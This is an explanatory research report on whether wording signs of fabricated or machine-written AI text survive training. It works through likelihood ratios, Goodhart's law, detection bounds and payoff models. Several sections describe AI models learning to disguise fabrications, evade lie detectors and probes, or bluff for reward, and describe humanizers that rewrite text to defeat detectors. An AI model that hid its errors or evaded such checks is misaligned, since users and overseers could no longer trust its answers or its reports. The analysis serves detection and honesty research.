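# Do the surface signs of unreliable AI output survive training against them?

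## What a tell is and what it would mean for one to survive

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently whether or not what they write is true. Some of their false statements are fabrications, such as an invented figure or a source that does not exist, which the model presents as fact without any grounds. Checking an answer takes time, so people often judge it by its wording. A hedge, a stock phrase or an oddly confident tone makes readers suspicious. Detectors, programs that score text for being false, deceptive or machine-written, often rely on wording too. But developers train models to avoid wording that people dislike, and other people rewrite machine text so that it passes for human. People disagree about whether these signs are still informative after such changes, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as a sign and what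 counts as its survival.

In this report, a tell is a feature of wording that is more common in unreliable (or machine-written) text than in other text. It may still be missing from most unreliable texts and appear in many reliable ones.

### Measuring a tell

The strength of a tell is its likelihood ratio, the rate at which it appears in bad text divided by the rate at which it appears in good text. The measure comes from diagnostic testing, where *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, defines it as the true positive rate over the false positive rate. For a detector, these rates are the share of bad texts it flags and the share of good texts it flags. A ratio of 1 means that the test is uninformative, as *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* notes. The ratio does not depend on how common bad texts are, but the odds that a flagged text is bad do, because they equal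 the odds before it was checked multiplied by the ratio.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured hedging in *Wrong with Confidence*. They asked five models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail removed, and coded the answers for phrases such as "I think" or "might". Hedges appeared in 24.7% of the wrong answers and 11.1% of the right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. Roughly 44% of all attempted answers were wrong, compared with 64% of hedged answers and 40% of unhedged ones. Hedging is therefore a reliability tell, meaning a tell that an answer may be false, but a weak one, because three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

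Most detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a text. A lower threshold catches more bad texts but wrongly flags more good ones. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains this measure in terms of patients. For text, it is the chance that a detector scores a random bad text above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hedging had an AUROC of 0.56 in the study by Sadi and colleagues.

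### Authorship and truth

An authorship tell is a sign that a machine wrote a text, whether or not the text is true. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study from the marketing agency Graphite, found that Anthropic's Claude makes comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as human writers do. That number compares how often the pattern is used, while a strict likelihood ratio compares the shares of texts that contain it, but the idea is the same. A reader who finds several such comparisons on one page has good reason to suspect that a machine wrote it, but no evidence yet about whether it is accurate.

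Authorship tells and unreliability can each occur without the other. A model can correctly restate a date from a document it was given, in prose full of stock phrases, and a person can lie in a plain, individual style. If a careful writer and a propagandist use the same model, their texts share authorship tells.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether a detector could use style to identify machine-written text and to identify false text. They had a language model answer questions about news articles and trained the detector on the results. It told machine answers from human ones with 83% accuracy. When it had to separate the model's true answers from its false ones, accuracy fell to 71%, against 51% for always guessing the more common kind, and some of the remaining success came from the false answers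 being longer. In another test, they took human-written articles and reversed the meaning of two statements by deleting one negation and inserting another. The detector was 53% accurate on these. They attribute the results to people changing their style when they deceive, while a model writes true and false sentences in the same way. Language models were much weaker in 2019, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. The distinction between detecting machine authorship and detecting falsehood still matters when asking whether tells survive training, because a detector can continue to identify machine-written text perfectly and still be useless against fabrication.

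### What pushes on a tell

Four pressures act on tells. The most direct is a training penalty, in which a developer picks out a pattern and trains the model to produce less of it. *Antislop* (2025) describes a pipeline that profiles the phrases a model overuses, builds a training set from them and trains the model to suppress them. The same project can also block the phrases while the model is writing. This suppresses them completely but cuts generation speed by 69 to 96%, which gives developers a reason to train the suppression in instead. Developers can also train against a reliability tell, for instance by lowering a model's reward whenever a lie detector flags a response.

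Preference training can penalize a tell without anyone intending it. It trains a model to give answers that people, or a model imitating people, rate higher. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If raters dislike a phrase, training will tend to remove it, even if it was useful.

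*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this happens to expressed doubt, because raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, although a scorer that rewards honesty should do the reverse. When the hedge came before the right answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one dropped by an average of 22.6%. These results are for reward models, so they show a training pressure against hedging but not how much that pressure changes a trained model's answers.

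Training can also make hedging more common, depending on what the judge prefers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares an image-describing model before and after training on preferences supplied by another language model. Hedging phrases became more frequent, by factors ranging from 1.2 for "possibly" to 4.1 for "seems to".

Developers usually put a brake on this process. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, explains that a model which learns too much from one reward gets worse at everything else. The traditional remedy is the KL penalty, a charge on the model during training for drifting from an earlier version of itself. The model's reward becomes

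score from the reward model − β × drift,

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To estimate it, the trainer samples answers from the current model and averages how much more probable they are under the current model than under the earlier one. A large β keeps the model close to its old wording and a small one lets it chase the score. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, also derives where the process ends up if it runs to its optimum: each answer keeps its old probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the total is 1.

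That formula implies that training can make a tell much rarer without making it weaker evidence of error. Suppose a reward model docks every hedged answer by the same amount, true or false, and β is such that the odds of hedging fall to a tenth. Given the rates that Sadi and colleagues found, hedges would fall roughly from 24.7% to about 3% of wrong answers, and from 11.1% to about 1% of right ones. The likelihood ratio would rise slightly, to 2.6, but very few wrong answers would still contain a hedge. For the ratio to collapse, training would have to remove a larger share of the hedges from wrong answers than from right ones. The KL penalty is also less common than it was. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for training agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, omit it.

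Rewriting by a third party happens after training and does not change the model. Humanizers are tools that rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human, and Novaknown's *How to Tell AI Writing From Human Writing* (2026) notes that free ones are now available. A humanizer changes the surface of a finished text. It is not designed to correct invented citations, and it may garble real ones. People also use rewriting to try to remove watermarks, which are statistical patterns planted in generated text that someone with a key can test for.

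The remaining pressure comes from writers and readers who learn the signs. Once readers know that a word marks machine text, writers have a motive to drop it, even if they never used a machine. An author writing for McGill University describes giving up semicolons, dashes and runs of long sentences to avoid being flagged. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in the abstracts of scientific preprints after March and April 2024, just when researchers had identified them as words ChatGPT uses unusually often.

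Human writing can also become more like AI writing. In a sample of 490,000 English web pages, Pew Research Center found that em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between the start of 2023 and the start of 2026, and words typical of AI rose from 11.9 to 26.0. Some of those pages are surely machine-written, so the rise cannot all come from people imitating AI. To the extent that people are imitating AI, the false positive rate rises and the likelihood ratio falls, even if the models have not changed.

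### Three outcomes and a worked example

Training against a tell may reduce the underlying fault, such as fabrication, so that the tell appears less often. It may remove only the tell, so that the model fabricates as much as before in wording that no longer reveals it. Or it may replace the tell with a new one, so that readers can still detect the text if they know what to look for. With authorship tells, the "fault" is that a machine wrote the text, so training can change only the tell.

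Some signs of AI authorship have clearly disappeared. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) counted words in 14,262 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" rose from 0.07 occurrences per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. They argue that authors avoiding suspicious words would have dropped all of them, and conclude that authors kept using the models but newer models stopped producing certain words. This is not decisive, since "delve" was the notorious word and an author could easily avoid it without knowing about the others. The timing that Geng and Trotta found also suggests that writers changed their wording. Probably both the newer models and the writers contributed to the decline.

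Newer models show some tells replacing others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, according to Druck, so a dash is now, if anything, evidence of a human writer. But statements about what something is not appear 12 times as often in the model's writing as in people's. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports a similar result from an update to the same study: 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns still occur at least twice as often in Claude Opus 5.5's articles as in comparable human ones. Some of these patterns may be older than the efforts to reduce em dashes, but a detector that looks for them will work either way.

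The outcomes are harder to separate for reliability tells, and a hypothetical example shows why. Of 1,000 answers, 200 are fabricated. A tell appears in 60% of the fabricated answers and 10% of the sound ones, so a detector that looks for it flags 120 fabricated answers and 80 sound ones. Of the 200 flagged answers, 60% are fabricated, so the flag is useful.

The developer then trains the model, with one of two results. Training may hide the tell, so that the model fabricates as often as before but only 12% of the fabrications show it. Or training may cut the number of fabrications to 50, with the same share of them showing the tell as before.

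| | Before training | Mark hidden | Fabrications cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated answers in 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Tell appears in fabricated / sound answers | 60% / 10% | 12% / 10% | 60% / 10% |
| Answers flagged | 200 | 104 | 125 |
| Fabricated among the flagged | 120 (60%) | 24 (23%) | 30 (24%) |
| Fabricated among the unflagged | 80 (10%) | 176 (20%) | 20 (2%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 1.2 | 6 |
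| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

In both cases, a user who only follows up flagged answers sees fewer flags than before, and about three in four are false alarms. But in one case a fifth of the unflagged answers are fabricated, and in the other about one in fifty are. The two cases look alike to the user because the share of flagged answers that are bad can fall either when the ratio falls or when the fault becomes less common.

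A test of survival must therefore measure both the fault and the ratio. Measuring the fault means checking answers against sources or an answer key, including unflagged answers, because a count based on the tell would show an improvement even if the model had stopped producing the tell but kept fabricating. Measuring the ratio means counting the tell again in the trained model's fabricated and sound answers. Both measurements would still miss a new tell that replaced the old one. If fabrications now came with a different turn of phrase, the old tell would score 0.51, as in the middle case, and only a detector retrained on the new model's answers would show that the information was still there.

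## The case that tells do not survive

People who expect tells to disappear under training usually rely on an argument with several steps, though they rarely write them out:

1. A model can produce the fault without the mark, for instance by fabricating in wording that does not give it away.
2. Training rewards the score that an answer receives, whether or not the answer is true.
3. Hiding the mark costs less than curing the fault.
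4. The search that training performs is strong enough to find the cheaper way.
5. Therefore, training against a tell removes the tell and leaves the fault.

The conclusion follows well enough. The premises are empirical, and each holds for some tells and some kinds of training but not for others.

### Separating the mark from the fault

Rewriting experiments are good evidence that marks of authorship can be removed. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used paraphrasing models to rewrite machine-written news passages up to five times, which weakened all four kinds of detector they tested. The rewrites mostly preserved the content, and a paraphraser that does this will preserve false content too. Raters scored 70% of one paraphraser's rewrites, and 83% of another's, at least 4 out of 5 for preserving content. After five rounds, accuracy on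 a question-answering benchmark fell from 97% to 95.5% with the first paraphraser and stayed at 97% with the second.

Reliability tells such as hedges are even easier to remove, since a wrong answer with "I think" deleted is still wrong. The exceptions are marks that the writer needs. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a spam message with a link to malware. The spammer can take out the link, but then the message is useless. An invented reference is similar, because removing the author, title and year removes the reference itself. But readers detect an invented reference by looking it up, so it is hardly a feature of wording. Hedges, stock phrases and tone can nearly always be changed without correcting the answer.

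### What training rewards

The premise about scores is an instance of Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in the data tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Here the pattern is that hedges tend to accompany errors, and the pressure is a reward that falls when an answer contains a hedge. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which what someone measures (the proxy, M) can stop tracking what they want (the goal, G).

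Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect proxy. If the proxy M is the goal G plus random error, the cases with the highest M tend to have both a high G and a large positive error. At the rates Sadi and colleagues found, a developer who discarded every hedged answer would lower the share of wrong answers only from 44% to 40%. None of the remaining answers would contain a hedge, so readers could no longer use hedges to pick out the wrong ones.

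In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes cases outside the range where the pattern was observed. Vague wording may be a fair sign that an ordinary answer is unreliable, because a model that has the exact figure usually gives it. If training keeps rewarding precision, the model may start to invent exact figures when it doesn't have them, and exactness becomes a sign of fabrication. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

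Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters students' grades, which raises the grades without improving what the students learn. Similarly, a developer who blocks the phrase "I think" removes the hedge without making the answer more reliable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case with length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Training then produces longer answers that are no better, so even if short answers used to be a warning sign, they no longer are.

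Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different aims, such as a student who runs an essay through a humanizer because the teacher uses a detector. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this category the "cobra effect", named after a story in which officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Rewarding a model for answers that pass a lie detector creates the same kind of incentive, even if the model has no aims in any ordinary sense.

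Goodhart's law does not make collapse automatic. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple case in which the score M is the goal G plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the effect is weak. For example, when G and the error are both normal with mean zero and equal spread, the expected G is half of M however high M goes, so higher-scoring answers are still better on average. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G are negatively correlated among the top scores. For tells, this means the danger is greatest when a few kinds of answer, which may well include fluent, confident fabrications, can score very highly for reasons unrelated to truth.

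The premise fails where the trainer can score answers on correctness alone. If a program checks answers against a key and ignores their wording, hedging doesn't affect the score. But most open-ended writing has no answer key, and the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized hedges.

### The price of a disguise

Hardt and colleagues turned Goodhart's law into a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule *f* that labels every input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant, who knows the rule, may change an input *x* into another input *y* and receives

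*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*),

where *c* is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant alters a rejected input whenever an accepted one costs less than 2 to reach. Jury wants the final label to match what the original input deserved.

Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that uses the number of books in a household to predict a child's success. The statistical link is real, but parents who learn of the rule can buy books and leave them unread. The school can respond by raising its threshold. Suppose that, on the game's scale, each book costs 0.04 and admission is worth 2, and that the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books. If it demands 150, a family with 101 will buy the missing 49 for 1.96, but a family with 100 would have to spend the full 2 and so gains nothing by buying. Hardt and colleagues prove that such rules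 can come as close as one likes to the best possible result when costs are "separable". In the simplest case, every state has its own price, and moving to a more expensive state costs the difference.

This remedy depends on the feature being hard to change. If books were free, every family could own enough to meet any threshold, and the school would learn nothing from the count. A language model can replace stock phrases very easily, so in this game a tell made of them is useless once the rule is public. Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian review network, half of them spam. They assumed that changing the number of words or capital letters was a tenth as hard for a spammer as changing the links or phone numbers. These were rough guesses, but the resulting classifier still beat a standard one when spammers adapted even a little.

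Hardt and colleagues show that with less convenient costs, Jury's problem of finding a nearly optimal rule becomes NP-hard, so on the usual assumptions no fast algorithm can solve it in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. The difficulty falls on whoever designs the detector, since Contestant only has to find a low-cost change that gets past a rule already in force.

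### When a penalty produces honesty

In Hardt and colleagues' game, Contestant can only change how an input looks. A language model that does not know the answer has another option, which is to admit it. A small payoff model compares its three choices:

- a marked fabrication, which shows the tell, earns 1 − λ*p*;
- a disguised fabrication earns 1 − *h* − λ*p*′;
- an honest abstention earns 1 − *f*.

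A convincing answer earns a reward of 1, and a flagged answer incurs a penalty of λ. The detector flags marked fabrications with probability *p* and disguised ones with probability *p*′. Disguising a fabrication lowers the reward by *h*, perhaps because the answer reads slightly worse, and the model gives up a reward of *f* by admitting ignorance. The table uses *h* = 0.1, *f* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.8.

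| Penalty λ | Chance *p*′ of catching a disguise | Marked | Disguised | Honest | Highest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Marked |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Disguised |
| 10 | 0 | −7.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Disguised |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 | Disguised |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Honest |

If the detector never catches disguised fabrications, they earn 0.9 and honesty earns 0.6, however large the penalty. Once λ*p* exceeds 0.1, the penalty makes behaviour worse by moving the model from fabrications that the detector can catch to ones that it cannot. If the detector catches half of the disguised fabrications and λ is 1, they earn only 0.4, which is less than honesty earns.

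In general, honesty earns more than disguise when λ*p*′ is greater than *f* − *h*, which is 0.3 here. As long as *f* is greater than *h*, the penalty helps only if the detector sometimes catches disguised fabrications. The trainer can also raise *h* by giving more credit for admitting ignorance. If *h* exceeds *f*, honesty earns more than disguise even when *p*′ is zero, and the penalty only has to deter marked fabrications.

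*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives the same kind of condition for people who face audits. In its example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2, and being caught costs a further 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40% it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The choice switches at 20%. Detection and penalty affect the choice only through their product, which suggests that a trainer could make up for a poor detector with a huge penalty.

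False alarms limit this strategy. Suppose a detector flags 5% of disguised fabrications and 5% of sound answers. With λ = 10, a disguised fabrication earns 0.4 and a sound answer 0.5, so the model earns the most by abstaining on every question, including those it could answer correctly. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti similarly conclude that when audits sometimes accuse honest people, welfare is highest if the audits are just strong enough to deter faking.

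The dispute is therefore largely about *p*′. If the detector looks only at wording, and the model can imitate the wording of sound answers perfectly, a disguised fabrication is no more likely to trigger it than a sound answer. A trainer who checks even a fraction of the claims against sources has a chance of catching fabrications however they are worded.

### How hard training searches

The payoffs show which answer training favours, but training may not find that answer. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that Goodhart effects depend on how much optimization power goes into the proxy, and the KL penalty limits that power.

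Suppose a model that does not know an answer is initially 10,000 times as likely to abstain as to produce a well-disguised fabrication. As before, the abstention scores 0.6 and the disguised fabrication scores 0.9. Under the formula Lambert derives, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a disguised fabrication against an abstention by exp(0.3/β). With β = 0.1, the factor is about 20, and abstentions still outnumber disguised fabrications by about 500 to 1. With β = 0.03, the factor is about 22,000, and disguised fabrications outnumber abstentions by about 2 to 1. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, because the model learns only from the answers it samples and may never sample such a rare one.

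For simple tells, however, the model hardly needs to search. Most of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected already had no hedge, so training only has to make such answers more common. A strong search matters more for tells that involve many features, where hiding only some of them adds little reward. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect adversarial effects in its experiments because its models were too weak for adversarial strategies. Models have since become far more capable, and the paper warned that its results might not carry over to stronger ones.

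### A ceiling for every detector

If all four premises hold, the wording of bad texts comes to resemble that of good ones. Sadasivan and colleagues used the total variation distance (TV) to prove how much this limits detection. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) explains it as one minus the overlap, where the overlap is the sum, over every possible text, of the smaller of its two probabilities. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common.

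By definition, a detector's true positive rate cannot exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. Drawing the highest curve that this allows and measuring the area under it gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At a TV of 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. Practical requirements can be stricter. Catching 90% of machine-written texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89. A better detector cannot exceed these limits, because they depend only on the two distributions.

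The theorem holds for any two distributions, but the forecast that detection will get harder also assumes that better models have a smaller total variation distance (TV) from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues say this is hard to verify and support it with two experiments. In one, larger networks came closer to an artificial language. In the other, larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, came closer to ordinary web text. The researchers made the second calculation feasible by sorting the vocabulary into five groups, which hides most differences between texts, so the true distances could be much larger and may not shrink in the same way. Chat models are also trained further to please raters, which can move them away from ordinary human prose. The patterns that Claude Opus 5.5 still overuses suggest that a very capable model can write quite differently from people.

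When applied to true and false answers instead of human and machine writing, the bound hardly limits a detector that can check facts. A person and a model can write the same text, but a specific claim cannot be both true and false, so the full texts of true and false answers barely overlap. The bound does limit a detector that uses only wording. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, suppose the tell, found in 60% of fabrications and 10% of sound answers, is the only difference in wording. TV is then 0.5 and the bound is 0.875. Once training hides the tell, TV falls to 0.02 and the bound falls to 0.52.

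### Pooling many texts

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a small TV makes a single text hard to classify but not a large collection from one source. Their example is a social media account that may be a bot. Each post carries only a little evidence, but the evidence accumulates, and the TV between collections of *n* posts approaches 1 as *n* grows. If the TV for one post is δ, their proof gives the number needed to reach an AUROC of ε as

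*n* ≥ (1/δ²) × ln(2/(1 − ε)).

For δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.95, this comes to 93 posts. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

The exact number is too optimistic. The proof assumes that the best detector reaches the AUROC bound for any pair of distributions, but in general it reaches the underlying limit at only one threshold. In the example of 1,000 answers, the best possible AUROC before training is 0.75, below the bound of 0.875. The best detector can always achieve an AUROC of (1 + TV)/2, and using that value gives (2/δ²) × ln(1/(1 − ε)), or about 150 posts. The reply still holds in substance because the number grows with 1/δ², so a gap one tenth as wide requires a hundred times as many texts.

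Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers, since one concerns the effect of the distributions moving closer together and the other how much evidence the remaining gap can provide. However, pooling requires all the texts to come from the same source, so an account that mixes human and machine posts does not fit the model. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) reports that even in purely machine-written text, the number of sentences needed rises with the share of passages that look human. The basic formula also assumes that the samples are independent, but posts on one topic tend to resemble each other. Chakraborty and colleagues prove in a second result that such dependence raises the number of samples required.

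Building the ideal detector also requires knowing the distributions of both human and AI writing. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that a designer can learn how an AI system writes by querying it. Human writing is harder to characterize because it varies with the writer, the genre and the occasion. Finally, the two distributions must stay different while the detector collects enough texts. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under idealized conditions, repeated paraphrasing guided by samples of human writing can bring TV arbitrarily close to zero. As TV approaches zero, the number of texts needed for detection grows without limit.

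Even when these conditions hold, pooling outputs helps much more with identifying their author than with judging whether they are true. All of a bot's posts have the same author, so each one is evidence about the rest. A model's answers, however, are a mix of true and false. A thousand of them might show that the model fabricates often, but a reader checking one particular answer would learn only the base rate.

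## The case that tells can last or that penalties can produce honesty

Some researchers hold that penalizing a tell can make a model honest, rather than leave the fault in place, if the detector is accurate and the model cannot drift far from where it started. Under those conditions, they argue, honesty is easier to learn than disguise. Others make an independent argument. They accept that old tells disappear but expect new ones to replace them, so that a detector that keeps learning keeps working.

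### When honesty is easier to learn

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) argue that developers can influence whether a model trained with a lie detector becomes honest or learns to lie undetected. They simulated a procedure in which the detector helps to label training data. Answers that it flags go to careful raters, who prefer the truth, and the rest go to cheaper raters, who prefer a lie if they don't notice it. Honesty is more likely when the detector catches most lies, when a strong KL penalty keeps the model close to an honest earlier version, and when the model learns from a fixed set of answers instead of its own attempts. In the payoff model above, an accurate detector raises *p*′, the chance of catching a disguised fabrication. The other conditions make a good disguise harder to find, since a model that never tries out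 its own answers gets no direct feedback on which lies go undetected.

Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the best-scoring model is still one that lies whenever the detector will miss it, so honesty depends on training not finding that model. They expect larger models to learn evasion from fewer examples, and they note that recipes for training reasoning models use ever smaller KL penalties. But lie detectors that use a model's internals also become more accurate as models grow, and Cundy and Gleave leave open whether the approach would work at the largest scale.

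The incentive can favour honesty when the reward depends on checked evidence. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked small models whether a program was correct. A model that answers "buggy" must supply an input on which the program fails, and it receives a reward of *r* if a checker confirms the failure. Tests cannot prove a program correct, so the answer "correct" always receives *b*, even when the program is buggy and the answer is a bluff. If the model's counterexamples work with probability *p*, honesty about buggy programs yields *pr* on average, and it should survive when *pr*/*b* is greater than 1. One model's counterexamples worked 73.5% of the time before training, so by this rule *r* had to exceed 1.36 times *b*. Across program checking, logic puzzles and school mathematics, honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run with *pr*/*b* above 1.

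When *pr* starts just below *b*, the outcome depends on whether *p* rises in time. A checker gives more reward as the counterexamples improve, so training can lift *pr* above *b* before bluffing takes over. In a logic task at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered in all four runs with a checker. It collapsed in all four runs that rewarded honest answers at random, although the average reward was the same at the start. When the reward was too high, at a ratio of 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. However, these rewards depended on checking counterexamples and proofs, so the results give little reassurance to a developer whose detector checks only wording.

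Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, come closer to that situation. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to reward a model for retracting or correcting claims it had probably made up. They trained the probes on examples that another model had graded by checking the claims with web search. During the rewarded model's training, the probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could not alter this copy, so it could affect the probes' scores only through the text it wrote.

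Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the corrections was easier for the model than evading the probes, though they concede that further training might change this. With the whole system running, false claims fell by 58%, but only 10 points of that came from better answers before any correction. The rest came from probes finding suspect claims and the model repairing them as it wrote. Answers contained about 63 checkable claims both before and after training, so the 10-point gain did not come from making fewer claims.

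### New tells for old

The replacement view starts from the observation that models have many habits. Claude Opus 5.5 has nearly stopped using em dashes, but Franzen reported many other patterns that it still overuses. Preference training pulls every answer towards what one reward model scores highly, which creates regularities of its own. Suppressing one habit also makes the model write something else in its place, which may become the next habit. In an extreme case, Cundy and Gleave made the KL penalty very small, and the lies that escaped the detector converged on a single template, beginning "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest", which a reader would recognize after seeing it twice.

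If new tells keep appearing, developers can keep retraining the detector. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports an experiment that used probes, which read a model's internal activity, and refitted them after each update to the model. The model's behaviour improved, and a new probe trained at the end separated good behaviour from bad about as well as one trained on the original model. In a passage quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that surveys the debate, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that regular refitting will produce models that no probe can easily read, whereas freezing the probe leaves room to train another one afterwards. The experiment counts against this, though longer or harder training might still prove Nanda right. The result may also not carry over to tells in the wording, because internal activity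 may keep information that the wording has lost.

The replacement view is much stronger for authorship than for reliability. Retraining a detector takes fresh labelled examples, which are easier to get for authorship. A designer can ask a new model for a thousand essays and know that all of them are machine-written, but to learn how the model writes when it fabricates, someone has to check a thousand answers. Deception is even harder to label, because it depends on what the model was trying to do. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, so they cannot tell how accurate a detector is. There may also be no reliability tell to find. If a model writes true and false sentences in the same way, as Schuster and colleagues concluded in 2019, retraining the detector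 will not help.

### Keeping a detector out of training

Training does not directly push a model to change features that its reward does not measure. A penalty on hedges does not directly target sentence length, so a detector that uses sentence length may keep working. Similarly, Bottman and Oblomkov found that after a model was trained to bluff in one of the logic tasks, a probe fitted before that training could still read the true answer from the model's internal activity. The reward for bluffing did not involve the probe.

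*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts an argument by Matt MacDermott, who uses a numerical example to show the difference between training against a detector and testing with one. Suppose 10 of 100 ways of training a model produce a well-behaved one, and a test passes 90% of well-behaved models and fails 90% of the others. A developer who tries methods at random and discards every model that fails will keep 9 good models and 9 bad ones out of the 100, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If the developer instead trains each model to pass, and models can easily learn to do so without behaving well, all 100 pass and the chance falls to 10%, because the test's likelihood ratio has dropped from 9 to 1.

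Keeping a detector out of training helps less if developers use its results to decide what to try next. After enough rounds of adjusting the method until the model passes, they have in effect trained against that detector. The held-out detector also has to make different mistakes from the one used in training. If both look for hedges, neither will catch a model that has learned to drop them, even if only one was part of the reward.

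### Judging text after publication

A published text cannot adapt to later detectors. This reverses the order of play in Hardt and colleagues' game, because the writer must commit before the detector's rule exists. A student who runs an essay through a humanizer today has to get past next year's detectors too. The 2024 conference papers that Kosch and colleagues counted still show the surge in "delve", although the word's use has since fallen back.

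The delay is a drawback, since a verdict on an essay may arrive after the student has graduated. A later detector also needs writing samples from the models and people of the time, and under the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved, it can't find a difference that never existed. The argument matters less for false claims, because anyone with time to wait can usually check the claim itself.

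### What a disguise costs

If hiding a tell makes an answer worse, it also lowers the model's reward, which favours honesty. The single template that Cundy and Gleave saw is evidence of this, since those lies escaped the detector but read badly. However, the template appeared only when the KL penalty was very small. At the default setting, answers were varied and fluent, and training with a weak detector still produced a model that mostly lied. Rewriting by a third party also seems to do little harm to an answer, since the paraphrases that Sadasivan and colleagues tested lost little of the original content.

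A sign of unreliability should be harder to remove if the fault itself produces it. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes this argument about a model's internal activity. A model that lies strategically has to keep its story consistent, so it probably needs to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth. FAR.AI calls such representations "load-bearing" because suppressing them tends to damage the model's abilities.

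Unreliable output depends on few features of its wording, and not at all on hedges or stock phrases. Vagueness comes closest to being necessary, because if training replaces it with invented figures, a reader can look them up. The evidence of unreliability then moves from the wording to the content.

### The dispute over training on detectors

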